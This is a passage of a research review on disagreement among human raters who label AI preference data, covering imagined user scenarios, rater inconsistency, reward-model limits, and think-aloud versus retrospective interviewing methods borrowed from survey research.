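Even a disagreement about length can depend on which user each rater imagines. For the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Someone standing in a jewelry shop would probably want the short one. The user's identity seems unlikely to affect which of two refried-bean recipes better imitates "Jabberwocky".

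The category of underspecified prompts may have little to do with users, although it sounds closest to missing scenarios. The published example is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes itself as a database server, and the other displays a command prompt. Raters could picture the same programmer and still disagree about what the task is. The 20% and 22% in the table are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often scenarios differ.

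When one rater calls a tie and another slightly prefers one answer, their disagreement is weak evidence that they had different people in mind. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a 2026 study of AI judges, five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. When two of them disagreed, 63% of the time one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

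### Why reward models are a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model does not always give two responses nearly equal scores when raters diverge, so a developer cannot rely on close scores to find such comparisons without paying for extra labels. They trained one model on HelpSteer2 to predict the combined ratings on the five-point scale. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 when raters diverged and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

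They also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify comparisons with strong divergence. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random divergent comparison above a random non-divergent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Similarly, an AI judge named a winner about as often in divergent MultiPref comparisons (74%) as in those where raters agreed (73%).

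Reward models that predict a range of values for each response did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A developer with only one label per comparison could use such a model to shortlist divergent comparisons, but it would miss many of them, and the shortlist would need careful reading. When Zhang and colleagues used one of these models to rank the prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and only eight were underspecified.

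### The same raters with a different question

Whether raters disagree about a comparison also depends on how the developer asks. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label the same 720 conversations in two formats, with two students assigned to each conversation. The conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. In one format, students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said how much better it was. The same students did both tasks at different times, with the order reshuffled.

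The students agreed about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but they disagreed about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, as they were for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 means identical. The students' direct choices also matched the preferences implied by their own earlier, separate ratings in only 60% of cases.

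Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of labeling depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item. But with only two students per item, a single careless answer can make an item look ambiguous in one format and clear in the other, which would reduce the overlap between the items that look ambiguous in each format. They also report that the choice of raters matters, but they based this on comparing the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, where the overlap was below 0.07. That comparison provides little evidence about whether a second group of people would disagree about the same items as the first.

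Whether raters see one response or two could also affect whom they imagine. In one conversation from the dataset, a user asks how much shrimp "someone with a shellfish allergy" can have, then suggests that three would be fine. The user may have the allergy or may be cooking for a guest who does. A second response that mentions guests could lead a rater to imagine a cook, but a rater who sees only the first response would not get that hint. Researchers should therefore look for disagreements in the format that the developer uses.

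### Raters who contradict themselves

Disagreement between two raters is hard to interpret if neither would give the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for this instability in two datasets that use 100-point scales instead of comparisons. In PRISM, participants chatted with AI models and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, people scored prompts for harmfulness. The researchers used software to find similar prompts judged by the same person and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

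Both figures should be interpreted cautiously. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figure uses a looser threshold and comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked about younger children. A rater who sensibly scored that prompt 20 points higher still counts toward the 35.7%. In a stricter analysis, they counted only gaps of more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning, or more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That left 78 of the 673 cases, or 11.6%.

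The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They sorted these cases by what they thought had caused the change.

| Category | Cases | An example and its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 |
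| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the task or pays no attention | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that a leader of an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 |

In the "Hello" exchange, the rater probably pictured nobody, but the proportions in the table are less informative. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with inconsistent scores, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also decided what caused each inconsistency partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

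Some apparent contradictions may come from a rater imagining different scenarios. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 93 to a prompt asking how "a security researcher" would reverse-engineer an app to find weaknesses without exploiting them. The same rater gave 12 to a similar request that began "I'm studying penetration testing". PluriHarms treats the two prompts as equivalent and attributes the gap to wording. But only the second prompt describes the person asking, while the first just mentions a researcher. The rater may have pictured a criminal asking the first and a student asking the second.

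Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority verdict. They split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and checking whether most of them scored each prompt above 50 for harm. According to the paper, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix gives counts instead, with 17 prompts changing when the panel came only from the more consistent half and 11 when it came only from the less consistent half.

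This test measured how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person. It did not use repeated items, and prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores, so a discerning rater may look inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters can change majority labels, but not that the excluded labels were worse. The researchers leave open whether excluding those labels would improve a reward model.

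Repeat ratings also miss a rater who always pictures the same unusual user, like the nurse who always imagines patients. Ghafouri and colleagues recognize this problem for raters who interpret a criterion in their own way, such as taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive. To detect these raters, they recommend statistical comparisons between groups or cognitive interviews with 10 to 20 raters. The comparisons would reveal an unusual scenario only if it were more common in one group than another. Like Eckman and colleagues before them, Ghafouri and colleagues propose the interviews but don't report trying them.

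### The reasons behind a label

Some researchers ask people to write down why they chose a label, often in studies of natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people gave different reasons for the same label in 16 of 122 items. For one item, some people assumed that the two sentences described the same event and others did not, yet both groups labeled the pair a contradiction. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which used the same data, found that people often chose different labels because they were answering different questions about the text.

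A person's reasoning can also change while the label stays the same. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged the same statements against a written description and against an image. The researchers compared each person's two explanations for 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of the 850 pairs, the label stayed the same but the reason was different. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that people who reasoned the same way were likely to choose the same label, but that a shared label was weaker evidence of shared reasoning. All four studies concern relations between sentences or between a sentence and an image, so the rates may be quite different for preference labels.

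Written reasons may also be inaccurate. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report how they reached a decision, so in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* they infer each rater's rules from the labels instead. They used 350 conversations with AI systems, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a simple model that predicts the label from features of the conversation, such as whether the AI system asks a follow-up question. They then compared these rules with the rules they had inferred from experts' labels.

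Some raters labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the AI system had responded safely. They judged the whole exchange, although the task was to judge the response. Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. Findings like these can help narrow down which comparisons to discuss, without extra work for raters. But the features describe only the text, so they don't capture the person a rater imagines. For example, college-educated raters considered a response unsafe when it could be taken as advising tea for a cough, while raters with less education considered it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in perspective, but the two groups may also have pictured different coughs.

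### Values, measurement or noise

Researchers mainly attribute disagreement between raters to differences in values, a task that failed to measure what the developer wanted, or noise that a better statistical model could account for.

The best evidence for differing values comes from experts who received the same training and still disagreed. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used a detailed rubric and first practiced together for 90 minutes. Their inter-rater reliability was still only 0.09 to 0.30, where values below 0.40 count as poor. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

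The raters also differed systematically. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of AI, including almost all of those that a second psychiatrist gave a 4. In a later interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More practice or more raters would not remove this difference in standards.

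But the stricter psychiatrist also mentioned missing information, such as how isolated the user was and what help they could reach, and said "we don't know these things about the user". The difference in standards may therefore be partly about how to treat an unknown person. The psychiatrist might have been less strict about a user known to have a therapist. The study cannot settle this because it had three raters and interviewed them about their general approach rather than particular responses.

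Disagreement between raters may reflect failed measurement, since people with identical values will disagree if they are answering different questions. The raters who judged the whole conversation instead of the response are a clear example. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to build a personalized reward model for someone who merely understood "helpful" differently. Differing scenarios fit this explanation well, since two raters can care equally about a pregnant woman's safety even if only one has thought of her. But improving the question may still involve values. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires choosing between competing views of what matters. A developer who tells raters to picture a typical user has made such a choice, because that instruction gives less weight to unusual users.

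Those who favor a better noise model can reply that statisticians already have models that separate raters' tendencies from the difficulty of items. If a rater chooses A three times out of four, such a model can use this as evidence of a weak preference for A. Zhang and colleagues provide some support, because one of their models that predicts a range of values was better at detecting divergence and just as accurate at predicting choices. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise model would treat a meaningless score for "Hello" and a considered but changeable view as the same kind of variation.

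### Choosing comparisons for interviews

A researcher can use what is already known about a comparison to decide whether to discuss it with raters. The rule below follows from the studies above, but nobody appears to have tested it.

| Evidence | Interview first | Leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two plausible users would need different responses | The same response is better for every plausible user |
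| Labels | Raters firmly choose opposite responses | One rater calls a tie and another has a slight preference |
| Repeat ratings | Each rater makes the same choice again | Raters contradict their own earlier choices |

The prompt matters most in judging whether a disagreement comes from differing scenarios. Before looking at the labels, the researcher should try to describe two realistic users for whom different responses would be better. This is easy for the ibuprofen question and nearly impossible for a question about the capital of France. The researcher should also check both responses for factual mistakes, since raters may disagree only because some of them noticed an error.

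The strength of a preference is harder to compare across teams. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's labels clustered around "better" and another's around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, although the prompts also differed. Whether a choice counts as firm should therefore depend on how that team usually answers.

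Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. A disagreement that persists suggests a lasting difference in tastes, values or habitual scenarios, which an interview can explore. One that doesn't persist often means that raters had no real preference. It can also mean that a rater pictured a different user the second time, so a few of these comparisons belong in the sample if the prompt clearly allows for different users.

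Interviews should also cover some comparisons on which all the raters agreed. With the 60/40 split in the ibuprofen example, three randomly chosen raters would all make the same choice 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the comparison would look unanimous. Raters may also choose the same response while imagining different people, as when one prefers the cautious ibuprofen answer for a pregnant woman and another for a man with kidney disease.

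Unanimous comparisons can also serve as a baseline for disputed ones, provided their prompts could plausibly come from an equally wide range of users. If raters who agree imagine as wide a variety of users as raters who disagree, differing scenarios probably don't explain the disagreement.

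## Choosing between think-aloud and retrospective probing

After choosing which comparisons to discuss, a researcher can find out what raters had in mind in two main ways. Raters can think aloud while they choose, or choose in silence and then answer a question, which survey researchers call a retrospective probe. Thinking aloud may change the choice, while a probe may lead raters to describe a user they didn't imagine while choosing.

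### From the laboratory to the survey interview

For much of the 20th century, psychologists treated what people said about their own thinking as a source of ideas but not as evidence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that such reports are data like any other, provided researchers have a theory of how people produce them. In their example, someone who has solved a problem and says "yes" when asked whether they broke it into smaller goals may be guessing, but someone who immediately names specific goals that fit the problem is probably remembering them.

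Survey researchers took an interest in cognitive psychology at about the same time. In *A Conversation with Monroe Sirken* (2008), Sirken recalls that his office at the US National Center for Health Statistics struggled to review questionnaires because designing them was "a craft rather than a science". In the early 1980s he took part in a seminar that brought survey researchers and cognitive psychologists together. An early project tested a questionnaire on dental health by having trained staff conduct cognitive interviews with recruits in a laboratory. The traditional test would have sent Census interviewers to people's homes to ask the questions under normal conditions.

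Interviewers gradually became more active. In their 2007 review *The Practice of Cognitive Interviewing*, Beatty and Willis contrast interviewers who mainly help people think aloud with interviewers who direct the conversation through probes. Conrad and Blair, in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, describe many combinations of the two, with probes written in advance or improvised. Researchers still use both thinking aloud and probing. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a study that developed a questionnaire about lucky finds on apps such as Instagram, names them as the two main techniques.

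### One comparison, two interviews

The two sessions below are invented. In each, a rater judges the ibuprofen comparison.

In the think-aloud session, the interviewer asks the rater to say whatever goes through her mind and does not mention users. If she falls silent, the interviewer says only "Please keep talking".

> *Invented transcript:* "Can I take ibuprofen for a cold? OK. A says yes, and then the dose, same as on my packet at home. B... do you have kidney disease, or are you pregnant? Hm. Well, she could be. But it's only a cold, and B hasn't answered the question. I'd say A. Slightly better."

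In the probing session, another rater reads in silence and also marks A as slightly better. The interviewer covers the text and asks what, if anything, came to mind about the person who wrote the prompt. "Not much," he says. "Someone normal, I suppose. An adult." The interviewer asks when that occurred to him, and he says, "Just now, really."

The first rater mentions a possible pregnancy only after it comes up in B, then sets it aside. If the interviewer had waited until the end to ask, the rater might have reported only that she imagined someone with a cold. The second rater's "adult" could be a faint memory or a polite attempt to answer the question. His last remark suggests the latter, but an interviewer who stopped one question earlier would have recorded a healthy adult as his imagined user.

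### What people can report

According to Ericsson and Simon, whatever people attend to passes through short-term memory, which holds a little information for a short time. People can report a thought while it is still there. After that, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable, and they cannot retrieve something they never attended to. A report is therefore trustworthy if the thought was in short-term memory, the person can put it into words, and being asked to report it does not change the thinking.

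The last condition depends on the instructions. Saying a thought that is already in words requires the least extra work. Describing a mental picture means translating it into words, which takes time but should not alter the picture. A researcher who asks for only one kind of thought, or for an explanation, risks changing the rater's thinking. In a study that Ericsson and Simon cite, drivers had to report every traffic hazard they noticed, so they had to keep checking whether each thing on the road counted as a hazard. A rater told to "mention anyone you are picturing" would have to keep checking for a user in the same way.

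A rater may act on an assumption without ever thinking about it. For example, someone who chooses response A because nothing about it seems dangerous has acted as if the user were healthy, but may never have thought about the user's health. Neither think-aloud nor retrospective probing can recover a thought that did not occur. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a rater never mentions the user, the researcher cannot conclude that the rater assumed nothing about the user.

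Practice makes this problem worse, because people stop attending to steps they have repeated many times. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people memorized pairs of words and then reported any earlier word that had helped them connect a pair. Those who went through the list ten more times after learning it reported such links less often. Similarly, a rater who wondered on the first day who was asking may no longer do so after several hundred comparisons. *EmpathiSEr* (2025), which used cognitive interviews to test questionnaires for software engineers, also warns that the interviews reveal little when people answer automatically. A researcher should therefore interview some raters in their first days and some experienced ones, without assuming that the two groups think alike.

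### Whom raters pictured and why they chose

The best-known case against verbal reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They reviewed earlier experiments and ran several of their own, changing one feature of a situation, measuring its effect, and asking people what had influenced them.

| What people did | What the researchers measured | What people said |
|---|---|---|
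| 52 passersby in a store chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings | People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost | Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it |
| 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then named a detergent and other items | The pairs doubled the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs, and about a third accepted their influence in reply to a direct question |
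| 152 students read a scene from a novel, some without a passage about a baby's messy crib | The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact | 86% of those who had read the passage said that it increased the impact |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by naming whatever causes seem plausible, without observing the actual causes. The third experiment is good evidence for this, because students who had not seen the passage predicted nearly the same effect that the others reported.

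They also acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The passersby might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also did not rule out that people could report accurately in some circumstances, for instance if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

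Ericsson and Simon replied that these studies asked for information that people had no reason to remember. Some questions contained enough background for people to work out an answer without consulting their memory. Others asked people why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, or how they would have reacted in other circumstances. In many of the studies, the questions also came too long after the events they asked about. People did much better when the questions were improved. In a card-sorting experiment, participants gave a reason that fitted where they had put the card in all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

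The reply does not show that people's stated reasons are trustworthy. The interviewers in the stocking study asked for reasons right after people chose, so delay cannot explain that result. Sorting cards by a rule is also much simpler than weighing two pieces of advice. Ericsson and Simon's theory is hard to test with such cases, because when a report is wrong, they can say the person never attended to the information. They admit they could only speculate about what participants in the disputed studies had attended to.

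The two sides agree, though, that people can report what they are attending to, including an imagined scenario. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows "the focus of his attention at any given point of time", so a rater who pictured a pregnant woman can report her. Whether picturing her made the rater choose B is a question about causes, which people answer poorly. Conrad and Blair cite studies that found people less able to report on their thinking when asked "why" or asked for a preference. Interviewers should therefore ask raters whom they had in mind, and an experiment should test whether that affected their choice.

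*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the reasons people give for preference labels by adapting a test for choice blindness, in which a person picks one option and the researcher then presents the other as that person's choice. Fifty online participants compared AI responses, with 200 such swaps in total. Some participants defended the response they had rejected by pointing to its features. Others did not identify the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have kept some memory of that choice. Other reasons were so vague that they could apply to either response. A fluent explanation given after labeling is therefore poor evidence of what the rater thought before labeling.

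### Whether thinking aloud changes the choice

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether talking affects performance by having 24 students solve four kinds of problem, each under a different condition, such as working silently or thinking aloud. For each combination of problem and condition, six students solved 45 problems each.

Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, because students had to remember partial sums while talking. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose which of two gambles was worth more on average, a task where the theory predicts no change. For example, a 54% chance of winning $4.30 is worth $2.32 on average, slightly more than the $2.21 for a 32% chance of winning $6.90. Accuracy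 did not change significantly for anagrams or pattern-completion puzzles. Students who thought aloud also took 22% longer on the gambles and 44% longer on the anagrams.

Of the four tasks, the gambles are most like a preference comparison, since students had to choose between two options. Russo and colleagues speculate that students took fewer shortcuts in their multiplication because an experimenter was listening. Similarly, a rater who normally picks whichever response looks more complete might start to consider the user when an interviewer is listening. The interviews would then show raters picturing users more often than they do at work.

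*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, and its results are more reassuring. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero, with a correlation of −0.03. When researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, performance improved. However, an average of zero is compatible with Russo and colleagues' finding that thinking aloud improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

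These studies mostly measured whether people got the right answer, but many preference comparisons have no right answer. A researcher can instead give the same comparisons to a silent group and check whether it chooses response A as often as the think-aloud group does. An interview study is too small for this check to be precise. If 60% of silent raters choose A, detecting a rise to 70% among raters who think aloud takes about 350 raters in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Pooling several comparisons would reveal a general tendency, such as a shift toward more cautious responses, but would miss changes that cancel out across comparisons.

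### Asking afterwards, with or without the text

Russo and colleagues also compared thinking aloud with reports that students gave immediately after solving a problem in silence. Some students saw only their answer while they reported, and others saw the problem again.

When students recalled their thinking with only their answer in view, they made 4.6 statements about each pattern puzzle, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud. For addition, they made 7.6, compared with 10.1. But when they saw the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements, more than when thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that students were partly reconstructing the solution, since anyone can look at a sum and describe how to add it. The researchers had no perfect record of what students had thought, so they could not say how many of the statements were invented.

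In the same way, anyone can look at the ibuprofen prompt and describe a person who might have typed it, so the interviewer should cover the text before asking the first probe, then uncover it for more detailed questions. Details the rater mentions only after seeing the text again are weaker evidence of what they pictured while choosing.

Asking afterwards can also change the choice if the rater expects the question. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, students who knew they would have to report sometimes performed differently, even though they solved the problems in silence. They may have memorized a few steps to have something to say. A rater who has answered one probe about the user will expect another and may start picturing people in preparation, so only the first probe in a session can be a surprise.

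Few studies have compared complete interviewing styles. Conrad and Blair compared usual practice with a version in which interviewers could probe only when a person's words gave an explicit sign of trouble. The restricted version identified fewer problems with the survey questions, but more reliably. Even so, they found verbal reports hard to interpret consistently under either approach. The restricted version would also miss some imagined scenarios, because a rater who assumes the user is healthy shows no sign of trouble that would allow the interviewer to ask about it.

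### What raters do while they read

Researchers have better evidence about how preference raters read than about what they think. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues hired 300 people online to judge 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three raters per comparison. They blurred the text until a rater moved the mouse over it, which let them record what each rater read, in what order and for how long.

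Raters returned to some part of the comparison in 54% of cases. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, the rejected response in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%, although the study's abstract says they rarely went back to the prompt. Some may have reread the prompt to check who was asking, and others only to check the wording.

In the other three quarters of cases, whatever the rater assumed about the user came from a single reading of the prompt or from the responses. The two responses averaged 272 words combined, which takes roughly a minute and a half to read at the speeds de Langis and colleagues recorded, though using the mouse probably slowed reading. By the time the rater chooses, a first impression of the user has often left short-term memory, unless the rater has kept thinking about it. A probe after the label may then recover only the latest version of the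 scenario.

Raters also skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially one they later rejected. If response B gave a long introduction before asking about pregnancy, some raters might never read the question. An interviewer who assumed they had read it could mistake an oversight for a belief that the user was healthy.

The records also help interpret disagreement. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with others, perhaps because they were undecided. But raters who reread something were more likely to agree, so rereading is not always a sign of doubt. After each choice, raters picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. These reasons are too broad to show whom a rater had in mind.

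In a smaller study, *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they evaluated AI responses and found that participants read preferred and rejected responses differently. Neither eye tracking nor mouse tracking shows what a person imagined while looking at a sentence.

### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded preference raters thinking aloud as they labeled, or used cognitive interviews to find out whom they pictured. The closest work is Jafari and colleagues' interviews with three psychiatrists about their general approach to scoring.

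Researchers have used related methods on other tasks. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers watched people who had labeled sentences discuss their disagreements, and could ask about the thinking behind a label. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban Indian communities chose between medical chatbots and explained their choices. The researchers sorted these explanations into themes. But they had given participants the disease scenarios, so participants did not have to guess what was wrong with the patient.

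Earlier work on user preferences often had people think aloud, according to *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), which deliberately collects choices between charts instead, along with ratings of how readable, precise and attractive each chart is. This method is easier to use with many people, but it would not reveal whether two people had imagined different readers for a chart.

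The work of transcribing and classifying every recording by hand was once a good reason to avoid the think-aloud method. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps and recorded 640 people as they tried to combine a set of numbers to make 24. There is no obvious obstacle to a similar study of preference raters, although a rater's half-formed idea of a user may be harder for software to recognize than an arithmetic step.

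### An order of use

The table shows what each form of interview would probably reveal about an imagined scenario. These predictions are inferences from the research above, and nobody has tested them on preference labels.

| What happened while the rater was choosing | Thinking aloud | A probe just after the label |
|---|---|---|
| The rater pictured a particular user | The user usually comes up, along with the sentence that prompted the thought | The rater can usually recall the user |
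| The picture changed after the rater read a response | The change is often audible | The rater may report only the final picture |
| The rater weighed several possible users | Some of them come up | The rater may reduce them to one |
| The rater took a healthy user for granted | The rater does not mention the user | The rater may work out an answer and present it as a memory |
| The rater pictured nobody | The rater does not mention the user | The rater may invent someone |

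Think-aloud sessions should come first, with a small group of raters. *The Serendiptionnaire* observed people using a familiar app before interviewing them, and found that this made their reasoning easier to follow. Similarly, the interviewer could start by watching a rater label a few comparisons as usual. The rater then practices thinking aloud on an unrelated task, such as a number puzzle, before moving on to the chosen comparisons. The interviewer should not ask about users until the rater has finished all of these, because one such question reveals what the researcher is looking for. The recordings show which users raters mention without being asked, how they describe them, and whether the prompt or a response brought those users to mind. These details help the researcher write probes that do not suggest an answer, which matters because people tend to agree with leading ones.

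A second, larger group then labels in silence. The interviewer probes each rater immediately after one label, without warning and with the text covered. This first probe should follow different comparisons for different raters, so that every comparison has some answers from people who did not expect the question. Answers to later probes are still useful, but the researcher should analyze them separately.

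A team that can use only one method should choose retrospective probing. Raters normally work in silence, so an unannounced probe after the label leaves that label as it would have been in production. It also works for raters who find it hard to talk while reading. However, raters probed afterward more often invent a user they didn't imagine while labeling, so the interviewer has to make it easy to answer "nobody."

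## Asking raters whom and what they pictured

Surveys often ask people whether they trust "most people" or how they feel about immigrants. Some researchers have also asked respondents which people or immigrants they were thinking of. These studies are the closest precedent for asking raters whom they pictured as the user behind a prompt. They also provide wordings to copy or avoid, and an experiment published in 2025 shows how strongly the wording of a probe can affect the reply.

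### Whom people think of as "most people"

Social scientists generally use the question about "most people" to measure trust in strangers. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, checked whether respondents understand it that way. They asked half of a British sample about "most people" and the other half about "people in your local area". Immediately afterwards, everyone said in their own words who had come to mind. Many had thought of people they knew, and they reported substantially more trust than respondents who had thought of people in general. For the "most people" version, 42% had thought of people they knew and 22% of people they didn't know, according to Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*

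Landesvatter and Bauer then ran their own, larger study, in which they gave 1,500 Americans three versions of the question online, in random order. After each version they asked a follow-up question, such as "who came to your mind when you were thinking about 'most people'?" The last column of the table shows how much more trust people reported if they had thought of someone they knew.

| Whom the question was about | Thought of someone they knew | Extra trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
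|---|---|---|
| "Most people" | 31% | 0.064 |
| "People you meet for the first time" | 30% | 0.037 |
| "A total stranger you meet for the first time" | 13% | 0.023 |

These differences in trust are small. The question about "most people" had a seven-point scale, on which 0.064 is less than half a step. The 31% of respondents who had thought of someone they knew raised the average by only about 0.02. The figure for strangers is also uncertain, because few respondents had thought of someone they knew. But the effect on some preference labels could be much larger, because the better ibuprofen answer depends on the user, whereas trust may depend mostly on the respondent's own outlook, whoever comes to mind.

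Mentioning a stranger more than halved the share of people who thought of someone they knew, but some still did. Landesvatter and Bauer also asked about trusting a stranger with specific tasks, such as repaying a loan or looking after a child. They hoped these details would leave less to the imagination, but slightly more respondents thought of people they knew, although the increase may be due to chance. One respondent, asked about leaving a loved one with a stranger, thought of a former neighbor who was a single father. A detailed prompt could have the same effect on a rater. If the user mentions a feverish toddler, a rater with young children may think of their own.

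Some replies were very specific. One person, asked about lending money to a stranger, described a "White man, about 60, good looking, widower". Another wrote "No specific person". The first respondent may have pictured the widower while choosing an answer, or only when the next screen asked for a description. Respondents wrote something in reply to 7,497 of the 7,500 probes, so almost everyone will answer such a question, even if they pictured no one.

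The published percentages don't show how many people pictured nobody. Landesvatter and Bauer wanted to know whether respondents had thought of someone they knew, so they put "No specific person" in the same category as answers such as a passenger on a train. That made sense for a study of trust, but a study of raters would need to separate the two, because a rater who chose without picturing any user has no imagined scenario to compare with anyone else's.

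### Which immigrants people picture

Like preference raters, survey respondents can picture different people when they answer the same question. In 2013, Braun, Behr and Kaczmirek reported on web surveys about immigration in several countries that asked respondents which immigrants they had in mind. Only between a fifth and a third had thought of immigrants in general, according to *Painting All Foreigners With One Brush?* (Wallrich, West and Rutland, 2020). Most of the others had thought of a particular group, often the largest one in their country.

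Wallrich and colleagues studied how such pictures relate to attitudes, using a 2016 survey in which interviewers asked 3,195 non-Muslim German citizens which groups they think of when they think of foreigners living in Germany. A Muslim group came to mind first for 81% of respondents, although Muslims made up only 37% of the foreign population. Respondents who thought of Muslim groups had more negative attitudes toward foreigners, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes toward Muslims. Those who named more groups had more positive attitudes.

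The gap between 81% and 37% shows that people can largely agree on whom they picture and still be wrong about the population. Raters could make the same mistake about who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen.

The exact words respondents used also mattered. Thinking of refugees was not generally linked to attitudes, but respondents who said "asylum seekers" were more negative about foreigners. An interviewer who hears "some hypochondriac" should therefore record those words rather than "a worried user".

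Braun, Behr and colleagues (2019), in *Using Web Probing to Elucidate Respondents' Understanding of 'Minorities'*, asked people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain how important it is for governments to protect the rights of minorities, and then which minorities they had thought of. They found only slight differences between the countries.

People who rate their own health may compare it with that of healthy friends, that of other patients or their own a year ago. Several studies have found smaller differences between age groups when the question asks people to rate their health "for someone your age". Someone giving preference labels may likewise compare a response with an imagined standard, such as what a pharmacist would say, without picturing a user.

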